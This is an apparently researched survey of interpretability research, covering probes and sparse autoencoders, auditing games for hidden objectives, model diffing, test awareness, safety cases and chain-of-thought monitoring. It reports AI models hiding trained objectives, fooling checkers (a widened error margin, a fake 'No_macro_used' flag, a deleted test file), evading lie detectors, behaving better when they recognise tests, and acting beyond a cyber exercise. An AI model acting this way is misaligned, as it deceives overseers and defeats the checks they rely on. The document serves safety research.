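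*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the work into two steps, reading and control. For reading, researchers give the model contrasting inputs and compare its activations. For control, they change the activations to alter what the model does. The simplest version of both steps uses a difference in means:

w = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

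Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the concept is politeness. Two polite texts produce the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2). Two rude texts produce (1, 2) and (3, 4), with a mean of (2, 3). The steering vector w is the polite mean minus the rude mean, (3, −1).

To detect politeness, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in w and adds the results. The polite texts score 11 and 15, and the rude ones 1 and 5, so a cut-off of 8 separates them. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of w to its activations while it writes. Adding w once to the average rude activation, (2, 3), gives (5, 2), the average polite one. Adding it twice gives (8, 1), which is further out than any of the examples. In a real model, adding too large a multiple makes the answers worse.

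The calculation takes very little computing power, and a few dozen examples can be enough. But w captures every consistent difference between the two groups of texts, so if the polite examples are also longer, it will partly represent length. The researcher also has to know which concept to look for and have examples of it.

Zou and colleagues used a variant called linear artificial tomography. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes it as subtracting activations in pairs, scaling each difference to length 1, and taking the direction along which the differences vary most. All these methods rest on the assumption that a single direction found from examples is good enough for much practical work, even if nobody knows how the network computes it.

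### Detecting something known in advance

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, so it had no obvious reason to want them to fail. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, a task that mattered to people outside the team. The test included requests unlike those in the training data.

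They trained their detectors on about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful ones came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. For the main test, they used collections of requests and jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. They expected autoencoders to do well on it, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

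The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single feature from an autoencoder could not fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features could, and they did well on new requests of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

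Some of the necessary information was missing from the autoencoder's output. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by almost 0.05 on unfamiliar data. They were unsure how much the result reflected a flaw in the autoencoders, since harmful intent may be a vague mixture of many concepts that even a good dictionary would not store as one feature. They mention that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour.

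Harmful intent is only one task, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. The researchers compared autoencoder features with five standard methods on Gemma 2 9B. Testing many methods and reporting the best can give a flattering result by luck, so they chose a method for each task as a working engineer would, by its performance on one set of examples, and measured it on another. They then checked whether the results improved when autoencoders were among the available methods.

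With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would choose autoencoders for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average as a result. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by providing few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, including wrong labels, or changing the kind of text in the test. Autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

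The failures on changed texts show how a feature's description can mislead. One feature seemed to represent living rooms and scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. It scored only 0.64 on French translations and did not activate on the French phrase. A person who had read only its description would have expected it to work in both languages.

A team at Anthropic had found in 2024 that autoencoder features detected biology-related misuse slightly better than a standard probe did. The team used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach, autoencoders beat the standard methods on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. But the standard methods were still using only the last token. When the standard methods could also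 combine information from the whole text, the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7 per cent.

More than half of the apparent gain came from a weak baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to weak baselines, because the studies also select different features and train different classifiers. Still, the stricter comparison weakened the case for autoencoders. The researchers had not set out to discredit autoencoders, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

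Wu and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison, testing how well each method detected a concept and how well it got the model to write about that concept. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features. A language model wrote examples of each concept, including 144 for training. The tests included difficult cases, such as a word used in a different sense.

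| Method in *AxBench* | Detection (guessing = 0.5, perfect = 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
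| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

In detection, a difference in means did as well as any other method, and autoencoder features chosen by their descriptions did much worse. But most of that gap disappeared when Wu and colleagues chose the feature with labelled examples, so the descriptions probably caused more of it than the features did. Counting words also scored 0.914, which suggests that many of the test texts contained obvious vocabulary. *AxBench* is therefore better evidence that features have poor descriptions than that they fail at hard detection problems. The result on harmful intent is stronger evidence against the features themselves, because Smith and colleagues used labelled examples to choose them.

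The critics' forecast has proved correct for autoencoders on detection, but not for interpretability as a whole if linear probes count as part of the field. A simple probe on a model's activations was nearly perfect at a task with obvious practical value. Some of the credit belongs to the academics who were training probes on language models years before either agenda of October 2023.

### Steering, and a rematch

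For steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include a chosen concept in its answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 gave 0. A method therefore couldn't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" until the text made no sense.

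Prompting, which here meant asking the model to mention the concept, scored better than the autoencoder feature in 94.5 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The simple difference-in-means vector beat the feature in 58.7 per cent, but both were far behind prompting. Prompting also worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the simple steering methods hardly improved.

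The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, since a signal that separates the examples doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction for both detection and steering. It came fairly close to prompting on the smaller model, which suggests that how researchers find a direction matters more than whether they use one.

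Autoencoders have done better in other tests. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which removing features stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, more effectively than the alternatives when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues described such successes as mostly "niche or contrived". Farrell and others had found autoencoders less effective than existing methods at a more important task, removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model.

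Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) retested autoencoders on *AxBench* in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the published descriptions were to blame for the features' earlier poor results, so they replaced these with topics that users had assigned to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and in few others became a candidate for baseball. They kept the 50 best matches from each site they used and tuned the steering strength for each match. For several of the sites, the selected features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original study.

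This is a real improvement, but the two studies didn't test the same thing. Wu and colleagues had to steer towards concepts given in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the pairs of features and topics that matched best. Their topics were simpler, and prompting also did better on them. The LoRA result came from the original, harder concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, and autoencoders were supposed to have the advantage of not needing any.

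Prompting still performed better after these changes. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison rather unfair, because chat models are trained to follow instructions, and they describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model. They recommend steering more for research, where it can confirm what a feature does, than for products. But the new results weaken the claim that autoencoder features are generally poor at steering, and they support Wu and colleagues' suspicion that bad descriptions had lowered the scores.

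The rival bet of 2023 has proved partly right. Simple directions are good enough for some important kinds of detection, and often better than a dictionary of millions of features. But a written instruction works better than a direction for getting a model to write about a topic. That comparison doesn't cover cases where an instruction would defeat the purpose, such as when researchers want a model not to recognise that they are testing it. It also doesn't cover users who deliberately get round instructions, which is one reason Wu and colleagues still want better steering methods.

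### The case for discovery

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably object that in all these tests, the researchers knew the target and usually had examples of it. A linear probe for harmful intent is useless to someone who hasn't thought to look for it. An autoencoder produces a list of features without a target, so its main value may be in showing people something unexpected. Critics cannot easily dismiss this aim, because Räuker and colleagues had also urged the field to discover new behaviour instead of analysing known failures.

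The DeepMind study provides some of the best support. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and found that one of them seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful one consisted entirely of instructions, so a detector could have scored well by learning punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe that won had benefited from the method it beat. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone.

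Kantamneni and colleagues reported similar cases. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that responds to full stops was surprisingly good at telling the two apart, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature seemed to detect bad grammar but did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the labels were wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the label for 25 per cent of them.

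The researchers then found that simpler methods could uncover the same faults. They ran an ordinary classifier for ChatGPT's writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it reacted most strongly to punctuation. Another ordinary classifier picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. These results weaken the claim that autoencoders are necessary for such discoveries. However, the researchers ran these checks after they had learned from the features what to look for, and a list of punctuation marks is much easier to interpret when one already suspects that full stops matter. A person can also inspect each part of a feature-based detector's evidence separately, whereas the ordinary classifier gives one combined score.

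These finds were mostly about datasets. Lindsey and colleagues provide better evidence for discoveries about a model. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they unexpectedly found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning rhymes. Nobody has shown that a simpler method would have led them to look for such plans, although a probe could test for them once somebody had suggested the idea.

Discovery still depends on a person understanding what a feature represents, and the automatic descriptions can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected Italian subjects with a score of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Dictionaries are also more likely to capture common features than rare ones, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data and Templeton and colleagues with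 Claude 3 Sonnet. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, since that behaviour may also be rare.

It is still an open question whether autoencoders are better than simpler tools for discovering things researchers didn't already know to look for. A fair test would give one group the autoencoder and another the best simple tools, hide the target from both, and compare what they found in the same amount of time. Räuker and colleagues' proposal to plant flaws in a model comes close to this, if the people searching don't know what kind of flaw to expect.

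## Auditing and other practical uses proposed in 2019

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger wrote in 2019, describes four uses that Olah saw for interpretability. In Olah's order of importance, developers could audit models before release, design them deliberately instead of by trial and error, give them feedback during training on how they reach their answers, and use them as microscopes for learning about the world. For auditing, Olah's team at OpenAI was already planting flaws in networks that year to measure how well its tools worked. All four uses needed better tools than existed in 2019, and Olah gave no dates for them.

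### The auditing game

Olah compared auditing to a mulligan, the free second shot that golfers sometimes allow each other. Developers would check what a finished model had learned and, if they found something dangerous, throw the model away and try again. He wanted tools that would catch problems reliably.

In the auditing game, one researcher modifies a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the modified network and must work out what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that people who could do this reliably would also catch real alignment failures. Hubinger added the condition that the model must not be trying to deceive the tools.

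The best-known version with a language model is "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", which Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in March 2025. They gave a model the hidden aim of scoring well with reward models, the automated graders that rate a chatbot's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of these graders, such as favoring chocolate in every kind of recipe. Then they rewarded it for exploiting all but five of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned the general aim. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

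Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompting tricks. One trick was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant.

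This was harder than Olah's game because the model concealed its aim, but easier because the teams could use any method. The result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since the three winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents that described the biases outright. The training data of a model that picked up a bad objective by accident might contain no such documents.

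Later tests made it easier to compare the tools. Anthropic researchers gave the same model to an automated investigator, which found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use secret information while denying that they had it. The most effective method overall for uncovering it was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, but several methods that read activations also beat simple baselines.

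The broadest of these tests is AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't disclose when asked. An automated investigator looked for these behaviours using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that needed only the model's outputs, especially ones in which a second model wrote varied prompts. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but made no difference when the investigator used them. Hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from examples, which suggests that the 2025 game was one of the easier kind.

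### Comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing, which Olah's team was also developing in 2019, is another reason to doubt that planted flaws are realistic. It was meant to compare two models systematically and describe their differences in terms of concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changed during training.

The simplest method is to run the same text through both models and subtract the average activations:

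d = (mean activation after training) − (mean activation before training)

In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues did this for models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, using only the first few words of unrelated texts. When they added the difference d to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even though the prompt didn't mention the subject. An automated investigator with access to these differences identified the subject much better than one that could only question the model. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the effect. Researchers who plant a flaw by training a model only on examples of it may therefore leave a trace that ordinary training would not.

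The strongest case of model diffing involves a problem that nobody had planted. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the activity of autoencoder features before and after such training. A feature they associated with a toxic persona controlled the effect most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would behave this way. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's good behaviour. The comparison explained a fault they already knew about rather than revealing a new one, but this is close to what Olah had in mind.

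A full training run is harder to explain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April only to selected partners, describes an attempt to trace misbehaviour to changes during post-training. This is the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had the versions from before and after post-training continue them. Post-training had increased cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked, and had slightly reduced concealment and destructive actions.

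The researchers then looked for features that could explain these changes, but mostly failed to find any. The same feature often affected behaviour differently at different points in training, so a rise or fall in its activity explained little. They had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the bad actions. In some cases, training had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

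Model diffing has therefore partly fulfilled Olah's hopes. It can identify what a narrow change did to a model, but on this evidence it can't yet give the continuous account of training he wanted.

### Tests that the model recognises

Comparing versions of a model helped with a more practical problem in September 2025, when Anthropic was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent in one set of tests, but its responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. A comparison of the model before and after post-training showed that some of the features whose activity had grown most concerned fake or suspicious content. The researchers used contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for test awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

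This result shows that part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement came from recognising the tests. It doesn't mean the model would misbehave 8 per cent of the time in real use, because steering can change other things too. The method was simple, and it changed how people should read a safety result for a commercial model. This is the closest example in the field to what Olah hoped auditing would do.

By April 2026, Anthropic was using evidence from inside its models on a larger scale. For Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline selected autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which one of these features was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was only reading about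 the subject. People reviewed the most worrying groups, and Anthropic sometimes corrected the training in response. This was a small version of the mulligan, except that Anthropic made repairs during training instead of starting again with a new model.

Some of the cases are striking, but not all of them need internal evidence. In one, an early version of the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally saw the answer in search results, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features connected with cheating became active once the answer appeared. But the model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading its reasoning could have caught it. The features' smaller contribution was evidence that the search itself was an honest mistake, since none of the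 worrying features were active when the model wrote it.

In another case, the written reasoning gave no clue. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway and set an unused variable, "No_macro_used", to true. A tool that puts activations into words described this as a trick to fool a checker. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, and did not test whether thoughts about a grader had caused the behaviour. When the model deleted a test file in a similar case, the tool again found signs that it was thinking about a grader, but the autoencoder did not. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include the relevant feature.

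Changing even a well-labelled feature can have unexpected effects. The researchers took a transcript in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials, and adjusted a feature for unsafe and risky code. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as expected, because the idea of searching didn't arise. But amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model identified the danger and refused. A safeguard that simply suppressed this feature would therefore have removed one cause of refusal.

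Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but did not say so. In test conversations that did not openly refer to testing, the researchers found signs of awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. They found signs in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company. A linear probe for this awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the tool that puts activations into words.

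They then repeated the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on an early version, using three vectors related to test awareness and several random vectors as a control. Subtracting the test-awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help users who meant harm. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without steering. This is fairly reassuring, provided the vectors captured most of the model's awareness of being tested, which is hard to check.

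Later models have made the problem more pressing. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user's sake, and that its internals indicated it knew at the time that they were transgressive. The model also showed significant awareness of being tested and graded, which it did not always put into words. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reported the share of test transcripts in which internal evidence linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. That share was 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). These figures count whole transcripts, so they are not comparable with the 7.6 per cent of turns for Mythos Preview. They also don't show, as cheema objects, whether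 the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and its author calls it tentative. If the result holds more widely, a good score on an obvious test will be little evidence of how such a model behaves elsewhere.

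### What internal evidence adds to a safety case

Interpretability plays a modest part in Anthropic's published arguments that its models are safe. In February 2026, Anthropic included "exploratory interpretability investigations" in its support for the claim that a model could not undermine its own safety assessment. Other support for the claim covered the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, its ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with deliberately flawed models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims, on matters such as the models' covert abilities and the monitoring of their work, to argue that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. None of the eight is mainly about interpretability, although the safety assessments behind them use it. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize they are being tested more often than Anthropic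 believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Based partly on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

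This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing. Still, the evaluator largely accepted the company's conclusion because the models were too weak to act on dangerous aims, and that reason will stop holding as models improve. If evidence from the models' internals could rule out such aims, the argument would not have to depend on the models being weak.

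An incident that came to light in August shows how much a pre-release assessment can leave uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the public version's cybersecurity safeguards.

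Anthropic had warned of reckless behaviour two months earlier, but it had evidently underestimated what that behaviour implied. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The proposal to use interpretability for auditing has therefore been partly borne out. Interpretability has helped people find planted objectives, recognize a misleading test result, and identify suspicious training episodes that they could then fix. Olah wanted tools that reliably catch any problem, but when today's tools find nothing, that is still only weak evidence that no problem exists.

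### Designing models deliberately

Olah's second proposed use had the longer-term aim of changing how people build models. He compared machine learning to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen that method may not realise what could go wrong with a larger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer calculate the forces, they will notice when nobody has done so. He hoped researchers would come to improve models mainly by understanding them, and that not knowing how a model works would start to look alarming.

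Understanding how networks work has shaped the design of some parts of modern ones. One example began with induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that these heads account for much of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. Later that year, Daniel Fu and colleagues were trying to build language models with little or no attention, which requires a lot of computation on long texts. They tested existing attention-free designs on small tasks modelled on what induction heads do, found that the designs did badly, and built a new layer that could do the tasks. A model with this layer and only two attention layers predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model of the same size.

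Vision researchers did something similar in 2023. Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that large image models had unusually strong activations in plain background patches, such as sky. The models seemed to be using these patches to temporarily store information about the whole image. Adding a few blank tokens for this purpose removed the strange activations and made the models' attention maps much cleaner. Meta has used such tokens in later image models.

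Researchers found these useful improvements to components by looking inside networks. But most progress still comes, as it did in 2019, from larger training runs and from trying many changes to see which raise the scores. Anthropic's trouble tracing Mythos Preview's bad habits to internal causes also suggests that developers are far from being able to design a model's behaviour. The prediction of deliberate design has partly come true for a few components, but hardly at all for whole models.

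According to Hubinger, Olah accepted the risk that better design would speed up AI progress because he expected the same success to make the field care more about understanding, which would help with alignment. If understanding could not compete with automated search for better designs, neither effect would follow. The examples so far fit neither case neatly. For instance, Fu and colleagues made language models more efficient, but their success didn't persuade the field to stop relying on trial and error.

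### Feedback during training

The third use was to judge a model by how it reached its answer as well as by the answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had suggested this in 2018, but warned that training a model to look right in an interface could end in "the model fooling us". A detector that works on an ordinary model may stop flagging bad behaviour once training rewards the model for passing it, either because the model behaves better or because it learns to behave badly without setting off the detector.

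Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave confirmed this warning in 2025 with a lie detector that read a language model's activations. The people who rated the model's answers recognised a lie only if the detector flagged it. With one common reinforcement-learning method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85 per cent of cases. But the same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

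Other experiments have been more encouraging. In 2026 researchers at Goodfire used probes on a model's activations to reward it for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims. When run alongside the probes, the trained model made up facts less than half as often as before, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues shaped training without rewards. They found directions in a model's activations that represented unwanted concepts and removed them during fine-tuning, so that the model could not rely on them while it learned. In models that would otherwise have become broadly malicious, this cut misaligned answers about tenfold.

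Anthropic has been cautious with its strongest models. It monitored selected features while training Mythos Preview but, according to its system card, "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". This helps keep the features reliable as evidence, but developers who repeatedly remove training data that the features flag may still end up favouring models whose faults the features miss. This pressure is much weaker than that of a direct reward, because people make relatively few such corrections.

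Olah's third proposed use has been partly borne out, because feedback on model internals has improved behaviour in small experiments. The warning that came with that proposal has also proved right. It is still unknown whether such feedback is safe for a frontier model.

### Models as microscopes

The last use on Olah's list was to treat a network as a microscope, a tool for learning about the subject it was trained on. For example, people could study the network behind Google Translate to find out what it had learned about two languages. This appealed as a safety measure because the system wouldn't have to act in the world. People could train it to predict, examine what it knew, and make the decisions themselves. Olah put this use last because he thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. He was right about that, since the leading companies now sell models that carry out long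 tasks on their own.

The microscope idea has had more success as a tool for science. The best-known case is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess without human games. In work first reported in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They treated these directions as concepts and kept only those that helped a weaker version of the program improve and seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions of the same kind.

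All four grandmasters did better on the second set. With so few players, some of the gain may have come from practice, and the study doesn't show that they won more games afterwards. They learned from example positions rather than a written explanation, so the researchers could teach some of AlphaZero's concepts without being able to describe them fully. Even so, at least some of those concepts were close enough to human chess for experts to use, which answers a doubt raised by Olah's forecast that the concepts of superhuman models would become alien.

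In work first published in 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a layer and matched features to as many as 143 known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules, compared with only 15 for single neurons. Most of these results confirmed what biologists already knew, which is a good check on the method. But some features were active on proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, and some of those entries turned out to be incomplete.

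In early 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported a result that went further. They examined a model that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which they proposed as a new kind of marker for the disease. This is the sort of finding Olah meant, because a doctor could measure fragment lengths without the model. The evidence partly supports the idea of the microscope as a scientific instrument, though doctors would need to test this marker on many more patients before relying on it.

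## Important developments that the agendas left out

The main agendas of 2017 to 2023 contained little about models that reason in plain English, or about several other lines of work that have since become central. In one of the Mythos Preview cases, the clearest evidence was a remark in the model's written reasoning, which anyone could read without an interpretability tool.

### Reasoning that anyone can read

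A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. By 2022 researchers knew that models did better on many problems when prompted to write one. In August of that year, Tamera Lanham proposed having models do their reasoning in text so that people or other models could check it for harmful plans. This would work only if the model's answer really depended on that text.

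Researchers at Anthropic altered models' written reasoning to test whether the models' answers depended on it. In July 2023, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reported that models sometimes ignored what they had written, depending on the task and the size of the model.

Lanham's idea became much more important when companies began training models to reason at length. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, and the company released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. This training mostly rewards the final answer rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that a model has learned to keep out of its answers. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in their task.

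That example comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by about 40 researchers, many of them from competing companies. Nanda, Hubinger and Hendrycks all signed it, although they had disagreed about mechanistic interpretability. Its main argument starts from the fact that a language model produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Nothing can travel from a late layer back to an early one unless the model writes a token and then reads it as new input. A model with 100 layers can therefore take only about 100 steps before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of steps can be about 1,000 times as long. When a task needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to put some of its reasoning into text, which people can usually read because the model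 learned to write from human language.

Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, would probably need long planning of this kind. On easier tasks, a model may still write down its reasoning without needing to. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in that reasoning too, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done its harmful reasoning in its activations.

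They also warned that the opportunity might not last. Training a model to make its reasoning look good could teach it to hide things, heavier reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable English, and new designs could let models reason for longer without writing their reasoning down. They asked developers to measure how easily their models could be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

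### The decline since 2025

The first measurements were reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that a monitor did much better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. A small model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning showed.

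By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new model, Astra, seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper, warned against a race into "unmonitorability".

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied what causes monitorability to change, using two proxies for it: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. The first ability grows as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining, so ordinary progress makes monitoring harder. Some design changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can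 increase control. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of the link with perplexity, and also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token. If so, it is an example of what Korbak and colleagues had warned about, because each loop adds steps that don't have to appear in the text.

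The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend when it tested models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

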